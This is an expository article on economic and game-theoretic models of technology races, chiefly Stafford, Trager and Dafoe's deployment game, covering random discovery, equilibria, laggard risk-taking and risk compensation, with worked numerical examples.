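# Random technical progress and the timing of deployment in technology races

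## Random progress, the limits of knowledge and the choice of when to deploy

In a technology race, rival states, companies or laboratories each try to be first to use a new technology. Economists have modelled these races for decades, at first mostly as races for patents. A newer and smaller group of models deals with technologies that can do serious harm if used too early. In these models, knowledge grows through chance discoveries, and each rival repeatedly decides whether it understands the technology well enough to use it. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) built a model of this kind in *Safety Not Guaranteed* and wrote that no earlier study had combined all of its features.

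Suppose a state is developing swarms of armed drones. Its engineers have just learned to build a swarm that finds and attacks targets with no human operator. They can also build an older, less capable kind that waits for a person to approve each strike, and after two years of testing they know most of the ways it goes wrong. The government can field the new swarm now, field the older one, or field nothing yet and keep learning. The new swarm offers the best chance of an advantage over a rival state but also carries the greatest risk of an accident. Waiting would be the obvious choice if no one else were working on drones, but the rival is, and it may field its own swarm next month. If neither side has won by then, the government faces the same choice again, perhaps knowing more.

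The state's *knowledge level* is how much it understands about drone swarms at a given time. Each kind of swarm that it could field is a *version* of the technology, and versions rank by capability. *Deployment* means building a version and using it to gain an advantage. Two versions can have the same hardware and differ only in the procedure for using it. In an example from Stafford and colleagues, President Eisenhower authorized American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons on their own if the Soviet Union invaded. The warheads did not change, but the new procedure created a more capable and more dangerous version because it made a quick response more certain and, as Eisenhower knew, an unintended nuclear war more likely.

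New knowledge makes better versions possible, and it also makes the versions that were already possible safer, because engineers have had time to test them and work out how to operate them. The newest version is therefore usually the one its makers understand least. Stafford and colleagues quote a 2018 RAND study by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, who expected the risk to be highest right after AI makes a new military capability possible, during what they called a "break-in period".

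### Three limits on what an actor deploys

An actor's *knowledge limit* is the most capable version of a technology that its current knowledge allows it to deploy. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union learned to build increasingly powerful nuclear warheads over the years, but at any given time neither could field one more powerful than it knew how to make.

An actor can also choose to stay below its knowledge limit. Stafford and colleagues (2022) described the major military powers as doing this with fully autonomous weapons, for fear that without a human in the loop the weapons might kill civilians by mistake or accidentally escalate a crisis.

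An *imposed cap* is a rule or agreement that forbids versions of a technology above some level of capability, even if the actor could build them. It might come from a law, a treaty or a bargain between the rivals. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) analyzes a bargain in which the *laggard* (the side with less knowledge) gives up one kind of technology and the *leader* shares other discoveries in return.

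These limits can look the same from outside. Suppose versions run from 1 to 5. An actor knows how to build anything up to version 4, a treaty forbids everything above version 3, and the actor fields version 2. An observer sees only version 2. Repealing the treaty would change nothing at once, since the actor was already fielding less than the treaty allowed. A discovery that put version 5 within reach would not by itself change anything either, though one that made version 3 safer might well persuade the actor to move up. To tell which limit applies, the observer has to know what the actor could have built, and outsiders seldom know that about a weapons program or a company's laboratory.

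### How long a discovery takes

The simplest way to model random progress is to divide time into periods and give each actor the same chance *p* of a discovery in every period. The modeler chooses whether a period lasts a week or a year and adjusts *p* to match.

The average wait follows in one line. Call it *W*. One period always passes. With probability 1 − *p* it brings nothing, and the actor is back where it began, with an average wait of *W* still ahead. So

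W = 1 + (1 − p)W, which gives W = 1/p.

At *p* = 0.25 the average wait is four periods, and at *p* = 0.01 it is a hundred. The actual wait varies widely. With *p* = 0.25, the discovery comes in the first period a quarter of the time, and one time in ten it has still not come after eight periods (0.75 to the eighth power is 0.10). An actor that plans on "about four periods" will often be badly wrong, and so will a rival trying to guess when that actor will finish.

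The constant *p* is a *hazard rate*, the probability per unit of time that something happens, given that it has not happened yet. Engineers use the term for equipment failures. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency, compares the hazard rate to a car's speedometer reading at one instant, and stresses that the rate covers only units that have not yet failed. If 400 identical research projects each have *p* = 0.25, about 100 succeed in the first period, 75 of the remaining 300 in the second, and 56 of the remaining 225 in the third. The number of successes falls each time while the hazard rate stays at 25%. Because the rate is constant, a project that has gone ten periods without success is no closer to it than one that has just started. This is a strong and not especially natural assumption for research, where failures usually teach people something.

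With two rivals, it is useful to ask how safe a lead is. Suppose the leader needs one more discovery to master the technology and the laggard needs two. Each rival independently has the same chance *p* of making a discovery per period, and neither deploys for now. Each period then has four possible outcomes.

| Who makes a discovery | Probability | p = 0.25 | p = 0.01 | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
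| Neither | (1 − p)² | 56.25% | 98.01% | Nothing changes |
| The laggard alone | p(1 − p) | 18.75% | 0.99% | The rivals are level |
| The leader alone | p(1 − p) | 18.75% | 0.99% | The leader has mastered it |
| Both | p² | 6.25% | 0.01% | The leader has mastered it |

Periods in which neither learns anything only postpone the outcome, so they drop out of the calculation. What matters is the laggard's share of the periods in which something happens:

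p(1 − p) / [1 − (1 − p)²] = p(1 − p) / [p(2 − p)] = (1 − p)/(2 − p).

Stafford and colleagues use *p* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.01 in their illustrations. The laggard draws level before the leader finishes with probability 0.75/1.75, or 43%, in the first case and 0.99/1.99, just under 50%, in the second. The probability is below one half only because periods in which both make a discovery count for the leader, and such periods almost never occur when discoveries are rare.

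So a lead of one discovery is a rather weak advantage. It still helps, because a laggard that has drawn level must then get ahead. With *p* = 0.25, the laggard masters the technology first in about 18% of races, the original leader does in about 76%, and they tie in the remaining 6%.

Making progress 25 times slower for both sides barely changed the laggard's chance of catching up. But the pace matters a great deal to an actor waiting for a discovery when its time is limited. Suppose the rival has a 10% chance in each period of deploying successfully and ending the race. An actor with *p* = 0.25 makes its discovery first 69% of the time, while an actor with *p* = 0.01 does so 8% of the time. The case for patience depends on how fast an actor learns relative to how soon its rival might act.

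### Disasters that fall on everyone

In the summer of 1942, physicists met in secret at Berkeley to discuss the atomic bomb, and one of them, Edward Teller, thought a nuclear explosion might ignite the hydrogen in the oceans or the nitrogen in the atmosphere. His calculations were wrong, but as Stafford and colleagues recount, the physicists kept worrying until the first test in 1945, which they ran anyway. The Americans had built the bomb partly because they feared a German one.

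Teller feared an extreme case of a *shared disaster*, an accident caused by one actor's technology that harms every actor. Accidental nuclear war and the theft of a powerful weapon by terrorists are also shared disasters. Many accidents do not harm every actor. When the American military moved quickly from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, crashes on American soil killed more than 15,000 people, so the harm fell on the country that had chosen the risk.

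When the harm is shared, an actor that weighs only its own losses will accept more risk than it would if it also counted the losses of rivals and bystanders. It also has reason to fear its rival's carelessness, not just its rival's success. This can motivate *preemption*, acting early so that the rival cannot act first. For example, a state might field a risky weapon partly to end the race before a less careful opponent fields a worse one.

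The *overall disaster risk*, the probability that the race ends in a shared disaster, differs from the risk of a single deployment. If each attempt to use some version carries a 5% risk of disaster, and the actor tries again after each harmless failure, the probability of a disaster within ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, about 40%. In an actual race, the number of attempts depends on what each side learns, when it learns it and how it decides to respond, so calculating the overall risk requires accounting for those decisions.

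### States, strategies and equilibria

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has a framework that suits a race. *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) traces it to a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley, which set out the first general model of a game that unfolds over time. Kohlberg and Neyman (2015) describe such a game as being in one of a finite number of *states* at each stage. The players choose actions, which together with the state determine what each player receives and how likely each possible next state is. In a technology race between two rivals, the state can simply be their two knowledge levels. If each rival has three possible levels, there are nine states, and a discovery by either one moves the game to another state.

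A *strategy* is a plan that specifies what a player will do in every situation that might arise, including ones the player hopes to avoid. In outline, a strategy might be to wait when ahead, deploy the best version when behind, and deploy the weaker version when level.

A set of strategies, one for each player, is a *Nash equilibrium* if no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, offer an "announcement test": if all the players announced their strategies at the same moment, none would want to reconsider. An outcome can pass this test without being good. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, the best-known example, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Mutual betrayal is therefore the equilibrium, although both players would be better off if both cooperated. Two states that each rush to deploy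 a dangerous weapon because they fear the other may be in the same position.

Race models mostly use a narrower idea, the *Markov-perfect equilibrium*. "Markov" means that strategies depend only on the current state, not on how the game got there. "Perfect" means that no player can gain by changing only its own strategy, whatever state the game is in, including states it may never reach. This rules out empty threats. For example, a laggard might threaten to launch an untested weapon as soon as the leader fields anything. The equilibrium excludes that threat if carrying it out would by then only hurt the laggard.

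Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, defend the Markov restriction as the simplest behavior consistent with rationality and as a way to take seriously the notion that "bygones are bygones". The restriction is also practical because it often reduces the number of equilibria, which tends to be large in dynamic games. Stafford and colleagues chose it to focus on material conditions, meaning the costs, benefits and likelihoods that the rivals face.

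If the state consists of knowledge levels alone, the restriction to Markov strategies rules out cooperation that depends on past behavior. Two rivals might each hold back only as long as the other has always done so, and stop holding back at the first violation. A Markov strategy cannot express that plan, because it treats a rival that has always held back the same way as one that cheated last year. Any caution in such a model comes from the danger of the technology and each side's prospects, not from trust built up over time. Real rivals may do better if they can observe each other.

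### What a model of a race can establish

In *Economic Models*, Gibbard and Varian (1978) call a model "a story with a specified structure" and say that anyone who explains events with a model makes two claims. The first is that the conclusions would be true if the assumptions were true, which is a matter of mathematics. The second is that the assumptions are close enough to the truth in the case at hand for the conclusions to be roughly true. The second claim can't be established from within the model. It requires evidence about the assumptions or the conclusions, or a second model with more realistic assumptions that gives much the same answer.

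If both rivals have a constant and independent 25% chance of advancing each period, the catch-up formula gives the laggard a 43% chance of drawing level. That result follows from the assumptions, but the assumptions may not fit any two real weapons programs or AI companies. Rivals read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and sometimes steal each other's designs, so their discoveries are not independent. There is also little reason to expect their chances to be equal.

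Gibbard and Varian advise varying a model's assumptions to see how the conclusion changes. If the leader's chance stays at 25% but copying doubles the laggard's to 50%, the laggard catches up 60% of the time. If the laggard's chance is only 10%, because it has fewer engineers, the figure drops to 23%. The conclusion that a one-step lead is fragile is robust to slower progress on both sides, but much less robust to one side learning faster than the other. Gibbard and Varian note that errors in a model's assumptions may cancel out if they are not systematic, but the effect of copying is systematic because it nearly always helps whoever is behind.

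Sugden (2001), in *Credible worlds*, takes a stricter view. He argues that theoretical models in economics describe imaginary worlds built by the modeler, not simplified versions of the real one. Applying a model's conclusions to the real world therefore requires inductive inference, and how far to trust that inference depends on how believable the imaginary world is as a way things might have been. By that standard, a model of a race with three knowledge levels and a fixed chance of discovery may be useful for generating hypotheses but unreliable for numerical estimates.

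The assumption of equilibrium behavior needs evidence too. Holt and Roth report that in many laboratory games people soon settle into the equilibrium, while in others it predicts behavior poorly however long they play. Even in the first kind, people often stray from equilibrium when the game is new to them. Holt and Roth add that many military and political conflicts happen only once, so the parties have no earlier rounds to learn from and must predict the other side's actions by introspection.

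## A race in which knowledge limits what can be deployed

In an unpublished working paper (November 2022 draft, marked "Preliminary"), Stafford and colleagues present a game simple enough for two people to play with a pencil and two ten-sided dice. The players represent two states competing for a decisive strategic advantage, the military or political edge that goes to whichever state first uses a new technology successfully.

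Each actor has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In the drone example, a state at level 1 has only just learned to build the swarm that waits for a person to approve each strike. At level 2 it can operate that swarm fairly safely and has just learned to build one that attacks on its own. At level 3 it has mastered the technology. The races in the paper start with one actor at level 2 and the other at level 1 or 2. An actor's knowledge level never falls, so the two are never both at level 1.

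### One period, in order

1. Both actors see both knowledge levels.
2. Each chooses a version without knowing what the other is choosing. Version 0 means waiting. An actor can choose any version up to its own knowledge level, so an actor at level 1 has only versions 0 and 1 to choose from.
3. The actor with the more capable version gets the first shot. Its attempt can win the race, cause a disaster or come to nothing. If it comes to nothing and the other actor has also deployed something, the other actor gets a shot. If both chose the same version, a coin toss decides who goes first.
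4. If no one has won and no disaster has happened, each actor below level 3 has a probability α of moving up one level. The two chances are independent. Then a new period begins.

Although the actors choose simultaneously, the more capable version goes first in the sense that, if it wins, the weaker one has no chance to win or to cause a disaster. Stafford and colleagues expect much the same results without this rule, because a win would still rule out a disaster in any later period.

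An attempt can fail because the new weapon has a design flaw or because the rival has a good defense against it. Even a weapon that works perfectly might not deter a rival whose resolve the government had underestimated. In all these cases the race continues.

### The odds of an attempt

The probability that an attempt causes a disaster depends on how far the deployed version is below the actor's knowledge level. The probability is δ0 for *full deployment*, at the knowledge limit, and a smaller δ1 for *partial deployment*, one level below it.

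The probability that an attempt has no effect depends only on the version. It is σ1 for version 1 and σ2 for version 2, and σ2 is smaller because a more capable version is more likely to settle the race one way or the other. The remaining probability is the chance of winning, so an actor at level 2 that deploys version 1 wins with probability 1 − σ1 − δ1.

In one chart, Stafford and colleagues set δ0 = 0.11, δ1 = 0.01, σ2 = 0.75 and α = 0.01, and vary σ1. When σ1 = 0.86, an actor that gets a shot faces these odds.

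| Knowledge level | Version deployed | Win | Disaster | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (full deployment) | 3% | 11% | 86% |
| 2 | 1 (partial deployment) | 13% | 1% | 86% |
| 2 | 2 (full deployment) | 14% | 11% | 75% |
| 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Version 1 has a 14% chance of ending the race whether the actor deploying it is at knowledge level 1 or 2, but most of those endings are disasters at level 1 and nearly all are wins at level 2. The risk of disaster depends on how far a version's capability is from the actor's knowledge. Version 2 is more capable than version 1, yet an actor at level 2 that deploys version 2 runs the same 11% risk of disaster as an actor at level 1 that deploys version 1, because both are at the limit of what they know. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also makes the risk depend on a distance, in its case how far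 the more advanced firm's capability exceeds a rising safety threshold.

Stafford and colleagues explain that a version's number ranks its capability, not a particular design. An actor at level 2 that chooses version 1 deploys a more sophisticated technology than the laggard's, with the same capability but greater safety.

The numbers must also meet two conditions. The sum σ1 + δ0 must be below 1, so that even an actor at level 1 has some chance of winning. And σ1 − σ2 must exceed δ0 − δ1, so that an actor at level 2 always improves its chance of winning by moving from version 1 to version 2. The numbers in the table only just meet the second condition (0.11 against 0.10), so full deployment at level 2 adds only one percentage point to the chance of winning, while adding ten points to the chance of disaster. Two other charts use σ1 = 0.5, σ2 = 0.05 and δ1 = 0.05, which give version 2 a much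 larger advantage. If δ0 is 0.17, for instance, version 2 wins 78% of the time and version 1 wins 45% of the time.

Suppose the leader is at level 2 and deploys version 2, while the laggard is at level 1 and deploys version 1. The leader goes first and, by the odds in the table, has a 14% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster. The laggard gets a turn only in the remaining 75% of cases, so multiplying its odds by 0.75 gives it a 2.25% chance of winning and an 8.25% chance of causing a disaster. The total probability of disaster in the period is therefore 19.25%.

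If the leader deploys version 1 instead, a coin toss decides who goes first. The probability of disaster falls to about 11%, nearly all of it due to the laggard, and the leader's chance of winning in that period falls from 14% to about 12%. The race is also more likely to continue, which gives the laggard more time to catch up and more opportunities to cause a disaster.

### Payoffs and the safe third level

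The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between the two, a number between 0 and 1. If either causes a disaster, both get −1. An enmity of 0.1 means losing to the rival is a tenth as bad as a disaster. A race that never ends also carries a small penalty, but that can happen only if both actors refuse to deploy even after mastering the technology, and in equilibrium neither refuses.

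Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had earlier measured enmity on the same scale in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). A team gets 1 for building a successful AI, 1 − e if another team builds one, and 0 if there is a disaster. Subtracting 1 from each gives the payoffs above. But their race happens all at once, so no team can wait and learn more. Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed, the team with the best combination of skill and haste builds its AI first, and chance determines whether that AI works or causes a disaster.

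In Stafford and colleagues' game, learning more can eventually remove the danger. An actor at level 3 cannot fail or cause a disaster if its turn comes. If only one actor has reached level 3, it deploys version 3, goes first and wins. If both have reached it, both deploy version 3 and the coin toss decides the race. Choosing a weaker version would only risk letting the rival go first. So once either actor reaches level 3, the race ends in the next period without a disaster.

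### When tied actors can both wait

Suppose both actors are at level 2, and both plan to wait until at least one of them reaches level 3. They learn equally fast, so each wins half the time and loses half the time, and there is never a disaster. To each of them, waiting is worth

½ × 0 + ½ × (−e) = −e/2.

Now suppose one actor departs from this plan for a single period and deploys version 1 while its rival waits. With probability δ1 it causes a disaster and gets −1. With probability 1 − σ1 − δ1 it wins and gets 0. With probability σ1 nothing happens, and it goes back to waiting, which is worth −e/2. Altogether the attempt is worth

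−δ1 − σ1 · e/2.

The actor has no reason to depart from the plan if waiting is worth at least as much:

−e/2 ≥ −δ1 − σ1 · e/2, which simplifies to e(1 − σ1) ≤ 2δ1.

Dividing both sides of the condition by 2(1 − σ1) gives e/2 ≤ δ1/(1 − σ1). The left side is an actor's expected loss from waiting, and the right side is the share of race-ending attempts that end in disaster. Only race-ending attempts matter because an attempt that has no effect leaves the actor where it was. Waiting is the better choice if disasters make up a large enough share of the attempts that end the race.

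With δ1 = 0.01 and 1 − σ1 = 0.14, one race-ending attempt in fourteen is a disaster, and both actors can wait as long as enmity is no higher than about 0.14. At an enmity of 0.10, waiting is worth −0.050 and a single attempt −0.053, so each actor waits. At an enmity of 0.30, waiting is worth −0.150 and a single attempt −0.139, so each actor deploys. If both keep deploying version 1 while they are tied, each can expect about −0.21, which is worse than if both had waited, as in the Prisoners' Dilemma.

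This calculation covers a departure of only one period, but an actor might plan to deploy repeatedly. In *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining*, a set of MIT lecture slides, Manea (2016) proves that checking single departures is enough in a large class of games if events in the distant future matter little. Here the chance that the race is still going after many periods shrinks toward zero, because knowledge keeps growing and mastery ends the race. More directly, a tied actor faces the same choice after a harmless failure as before it, so if the first attempt was not worth its risk, the second is not either.

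A tied actor could also deploy version 2 alone. The same steps give a second condition, e(1 − σ2) ≤ 2δ0. With the numbers in the table, it holds up to an enmity of 0.88, so version 1 is much more tempting. Version 2 can be more tempting with other numbers. With σ1 = 0.5, σ2 = 0.05 and δ1 = 0.05, the first condition holds up to an enmity of 0.20. If full deployment carried a risk of only 8%, the second condition would hold only up to about 0.17, and version 2 would be the first to tempt an actor away from waiting.

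The rate of discovery, α, does not appear in either condition. Payoffs count the same whenever they arrive, and the two actors learn equally fast, so it doesn't matter whether mastery takes ten periods or a thousand. The conditions change if one actor learns faster. If discoveries are rare and one actor makes them twice as often as the other, the slower actor reaches level 3 first only about a third of the time. Waiting is then worth −2e/3 to the slower actor, and it will wait only if enmity is below about 0.11, instead of 0.14.

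### Expectations and the choice of equilibrium

Both actors may deploy even when they would both do better by waiting. Take an enmity of 0.10 again, and suppose that each actor expects the other to deploy version 1 in every period while they are tied. Waiting for one period is worth about −0.120, because the rival may win or cause a disaster in the meantime, while deploying is worth about −0.114. So each actor deploys because it expects the other to, and the race has roughly a 7% chance of ending in disaster. If both had expected restraint, each would have had −0.05 and there would have been no disaster. Both outcomes are equilibria under the same technology and enmity.

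When the game has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues study the one with the lowest overall disaster risk. Their results therefore describe best cases, and they acknowledge that real rivals may fail to coordinate on the safer behavior. In their calculations, the choice of equilibrium matters most when the temptation to trade safety for performance is moderate, because actors then hold back only if they expect the other side to do the same.

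Stafford and colleagues write each strategy as three numbers, which give the version an actor deploys when it leads, when it lags and when the two actors are tied at level 2. For example, (1, 0, 1) means deploying version 1 when ahead or tied and waiting when behind. An actor following (2, 1, 2) always deploys at its knowledge limit. There are eighteen strategies. They consider only equilibria in which both actors follow the same strategy and neither chooses at random.

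### Why the laggard's calculation is different

A laggard that waits usually loses. If both actors wait throughout and α is 0.01, the catch-up formula gives the laggard just under a half chance of drawing level. If it does, it has an even chance of winning, so overall it loses about three races in four. Waiting is worth about −0.75e to a laggard, compared with −0.5e to a tied actor.

The laggard's chances are worse if the leader deploys version 1 in every period instead of waiting, because the leader will probably end the race long before the laggard learns anything new. A laggard that waits then catches up only about 5% of the time, which is close to conceding.

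But the laggard's alternative is worse too. It has no weaker version that it understands better, so it must either wait or deploy at its knowledge limit. With the odds in the table, 11 of every 14 race-ending attempts by a laggard are disasters, compared with 1 in 14 for a tied actor that deploys the same version.

If a laggard is sure to lose by waiting, its expected loss from waiting is *e*, the level of enmity. A fraction 11/14, or 0.79, of its race-ending attempts are disasters. It should therefore wait if enmity is below 0.79 and gamble if it is higher. A laggard that still has a fair chance of catching up has less to gain from gambling, so it will wait at higher levels of enmity.

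### What the rules assume

Progress in the game is independent and costs nothing, and neither actor can spend more to learn faster. Stafford and colleagues left out the cost of research to focus on the decision to deploy. They note that if keeping up became expensive enough, a state might deploy a risky technology just to end the race and stop paying. They expect this to be rare, partly because a state under that much strain would usually look for another source of advantage. They also found it difficult to name even one historical case in which research spending alone became unsustainable.

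Both actors also see each other's knowledge levels, which is implausible for secret weapons programs. If an actor at level 2 could not see its rival's level, it would have to weigh the possibilities that it was tied or ahead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies a related race in which information about capabilities can be public, private or unavailable to anyone.

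The model assumes that an actor whose attempt fails loses no money, gives away no secrets, learns nothing and can try again in the next period with the same odds. Relaxing this assumption can shift the waiting condition a good deal in either direction. With the numbers in the table, tied actors can both wait up to an enmity of about 0.14. That limit would rise to about 0.27 if each failure did the actor 0.01 of harm, a hundredth of the harm of a disaster. It would fall to about 0.06 if a failure instead taught the actor enough to raise its chance of winning the rest of the race from 50% to 60%. Real failures probably both harm and teach, and the balance surely varies from one technology to another.

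The safe third level matters even more to the case for waiting, because it guarantees that a race in which both actors wait ends without a disaster. Suppose that such a race still had a 5% chance of ending in disaster, because even a mastered technology can go wrong. The limit on enmity would then fall to about 0.05. If the chance were above about 7%, a tied actor would do better to deploy version 1 at once, even if it did not mind losing, because the version it already understood would be the safer way to end the race. Stafford and colleagues also analyzed the game without a safe level and report largely similar main results, but those results concern how the overall risk changes with the state of the race. The exact point at which waiting stops being the better choice is more sensitive to whether a safe level exists.

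Finally, the game covers only rivals for whom a shared disaster is worse than defeat. Stafford and colleagues give the example of two leaders who would each rather see the other rule the world than see both countries annihilated. Armstrong and colleagues made the same restriction, but noted that enmity could in principle exceed 1 if teams hated each other enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's success. The danger of a technology would give such an actor no reason to wait, so the game's central trade-off would disappear.

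## What the race model implies for laggards, safety research and caps

In the game built by Stafford and colleagues, the laggard often takes the most risks, although people often assume that rivals do so when they are level. A laggard may gamble on the only version of the technology it can build, then become more careful once it catches up, because it can now get the same performance from a version it understands better. Stafford and colleagues compare this to the end of a running race. Runners who are level have little reason to cut a corner if they might get caught, and runners who are far behind give up. The runner most likely to cut a corner is close enough to win by doing so but too far behind to win otherwise.

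### When a gap is more dangerous than a tie

A laggard's decision to gamble depends mainly on enmity, *e*, and on how powerful the weaker version, version 1, is. Stafford and colleagues measure that power by 1 − σ1, the probability that an attempt with version 1 ends the race in a win or a disaster. The laggard has no reason to take the risk if losing would do it little harm, and it has little to gain from using version 1 if that version hardly ever ends the race. Higher enmity can make up for a less powerful version 1, and vice versa, but each must exceed a minimum.

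Their Proposition 2 compares the product of the two quantities with a threshold τ, which lies between 2δ1 and 1 − σ2 − δ0 + δ1.

| Value of e(1 − σ1) | Behavior before anyone masters the technology | Riskier position |
|---|---|---|
| 2δ1 or less | No one deploys | Neither, since there is no risk |
| Above 2δ1, up to τ | The laggard waits, and tied actors deploy version 1 | The tie |
| Above τ | The laggard deploys version 1, and so do tied actors | The gap |

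The lower cut-off, 2δ1, determines whether tied actors can both wait. The proof assumes that partial deployment carries a low risk, that full deployment carries an intermediate one, and that discoveries are either rare enough or frequent enough. Numerical calculations by Stafford and colleagues suggest that the pattern holds more widely, as long as full deployment is not much riskier than partial deployment and version 2 is not too weak. They also found a special case in which both kinds of deployment carry low risk and everyone always deploys at the knowledge limit. Even then, a tie can be safer than a gap, because a laggard that catches up makes it more likely that someone wins or masters the technology before a disaster.

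### A worked example

The odds used earlier (δ0 = 0.11, δ1 = 0.01, σ1 = 0.86, σ2 = 0.75 and α = 0.01) show how large the difference can be. Stafford and colleagues chart which position is riskier with odds like these but do not give the risks themselves, so the percentages below are a new calculation from their rules.

In a tie, both actors deploy version 1 in every period, whether enmity is 0.5 or 0.9. Whoever goes first causes a disaster 1% of the time. The other gets a turn in 86% of cases and then runs the same risk, so the probability of a disaster in one period is 0.01 + 0.86 × 0.01 = 0.0186. Both attempts come to nothing with probability 0.86² = 0.7396, and with probability 0.99² = 0.9801 neither actor then reaches level 3. The race therefore returns to where it was with probability 0.7396 × 0.9801 = 0.7249. Call the overall disaster risk in a tie *T*. Then

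T = 0.0186 + 0.7249T, which gives T = 0.068.

Now take a gap with enmity at 0.9. The leader deploys version 1 with a 1% risk of disaster, and the laggard deploys version 1 with an 11% risk. If the leader wins the coin toss, the probability of a disaster in that period is 0.01 + 0.86 × 0.11 = 0.1046. If the laggard wins the toss, it is 0.11 + 0.86 × 0.01 = 0.1186. The average is 0.1116. The gap persists with probability 0.7249, as before. The laggard draws level with probability 0.7396 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0073, and from then on the risk is *T*. If the leader makes a discovery, it wins safely in the next period. So the overall risk in a gap, *G*, satisfies

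G = 0.1116 + 0.7249G + 0.0073 × 0.068, which gives G = 0.407.

With enmity at 0.5 the laggard waits and only the leader deploys. The probability of a disaster in one period falls to 0.01, the gap persists with probability 0.86 × 0.9801 = 0.8429, and the laggard draws level with probability 0.86 × 0.0099 = 0.0085. Then

G = 0.01 + 0.8429G + 0.0085 × 0.068, which gives G = 0.067.

The same method covers every level of enmity.

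| Enmity | Behavior in a gap | Risk in a gap | Risk in a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.14 | No one deploys | 0% | 0% |
| 0.14 to 0.16 | No one deploys until the laggard catches up | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.16 to 0.79 | The leader deploys version 1 and the laggard waits | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| Above 0.79 | Both deploy version 1 | 40.7% | 6.8% |

Over most of the middle range, the tie is only a tenth of a percentage point riskier, which hardly matters. But the risk in a gap jumps sixfold at an enmity of 0.79.

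The laggard's gamble is mostly reckless because its main effect is to turn defeats into disasters. If the laggard waits, it wins 2.5% of races and loses 91%, and the rest end in disaster. If it gambles, it wins 11% and loses 48%, and 41% end in disaster. A laggard with an enmity of 0.9 regards defeat and disaster as almost equally bad, so gambling raises its expected payoff slightly, from −0.88 to −0.84. At an enmity of 0.5, the same gamble would lower its payoff from −0.52 to −0.65.

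Enmity is relative to the disaster that the actors fear. If that disaster is nuclear war, presumably few governments have an enmity above 0.79, which would mean considering defeat nearly four-fifths as bad. If it is the theft of a cyberweapon, the same governments might easily pass that threshold. Stafford and colleagues think Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to catch up with a new American weapon, while Russia might. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that officials who find falling behind unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some laboratory support, though in several other models of technology races the close races are the dangerous ones.

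### How safer technology can make a race more dangerous

*Risk compensation* means taking more risk because a given action has become safer. It differs from moral hazard, in which people take more risk because someone else will bear the harm. In a technology race, an actor that used to hold back may deploy a more dangerous version once engineers make it somewhat safer. Its rival may then feel pressure to take more risk too.

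Stafford and colleagues illustrate this with a race that starts with a gap and an enmity of 0.3. They set σ1 = 0.5, σ2 = 0.05, δ1 = 0.05 and α = 0.25, and vary only the risk of full deployment, δ0. Behavior changes when this risk is about 17% and again when it is about 20%.

| Risk of full deployment | Behavior in the least risky equilibrium | Overall disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 17% | Everyone always deploys at the knowledge limit | Rises from 5% to 18% |
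| 17% to 20% | The laggard waits, the leader deploys version 1, and tied actors deploy version 2 | 9% to 10% |
| Above 20% | No one deploys in a gap, and tied actors deploy version 1 | 4% |

If engineers reduce the risk of full deployment from 25% to 15%, each attempt at the knowledge limit becomes safer, but the overall risk rises from about 4% to about 16% because everyone starts making such attempts. Further improvement lowers the overall risk, but never quite to its original level. Even when full deployment is as safe as partial deployment, at 5%, the overall risk is still slightly above 5%.

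Above the 20% threshold, the leader stops deploying version 1 in a gap, even though version 1 is exactly as dangerous for it as before. It waits because it now expects tied actors to use version 1 instead of version 2, so it has less to fear from the laggard catching up.

Stafford and colleagues proved a general result for ties (Proposition 1). If the power of version 1 is in an intermediate range and partial deployment is safe enough, the overall risk rises with δ0 up to some threshold, then drops to a lower level and stays there. They found the same pattern numerically for gaps.

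The effect also appears in the worked example. At an enmity of 0.5, the laggard waits, and the overall risk in a gap is about 7%. If safety research reduces the risk of full deployment from 11% to 7%, the laggard tries version 1 and the overall risk rises to 27%. The risk of full deployment would have to fall to about 1.4% for the race to be as safe as it was at the start.

Hostile rivals, by contrast, may already be deploying the most powerful versions they can build. Making those versions safer then reduces the overall risk, since the rivals were not holding back anyway. With the numbers in the chart, tied actors can stop using version 2 once its risk passes about 21% if enmity is 0.3, but only once it passes about 34% if enmity is 0.6. So a modest safety improvement is more likely to help between enemies than between fairly friendly rivals. Even so, in Stafford and colleagues' results,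 more enmity never lowers the overall risk and often raises it.

### How often safety gains backfire

Outside this game there is less reason to expect a complete reversal. Trager created a related model with Stafford, Dafoe and two other colleagues, and worked with the research group Modeling Cooperation on an interactive version. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by Modeling Cooperation, reports that risk compensation usually erodes part of a safety gain, although competition can sometimes erode all of it. Total risk increases only if the improvement carries over to every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers that combination "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

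Part of the disagreement probably comes from how few choices the game offers. An actor at level 2 can run a 1% risk or an 11% risk, with nothing in between, so a small improvement may either change nothing or greatly increase the risk it takes. With a finer range of versions, the same actor might respond to a small improvement by taking only slightly more risk. Real decisions are sometimes all-or-nothing too, however, such as whether a military keeps a human in the loop.

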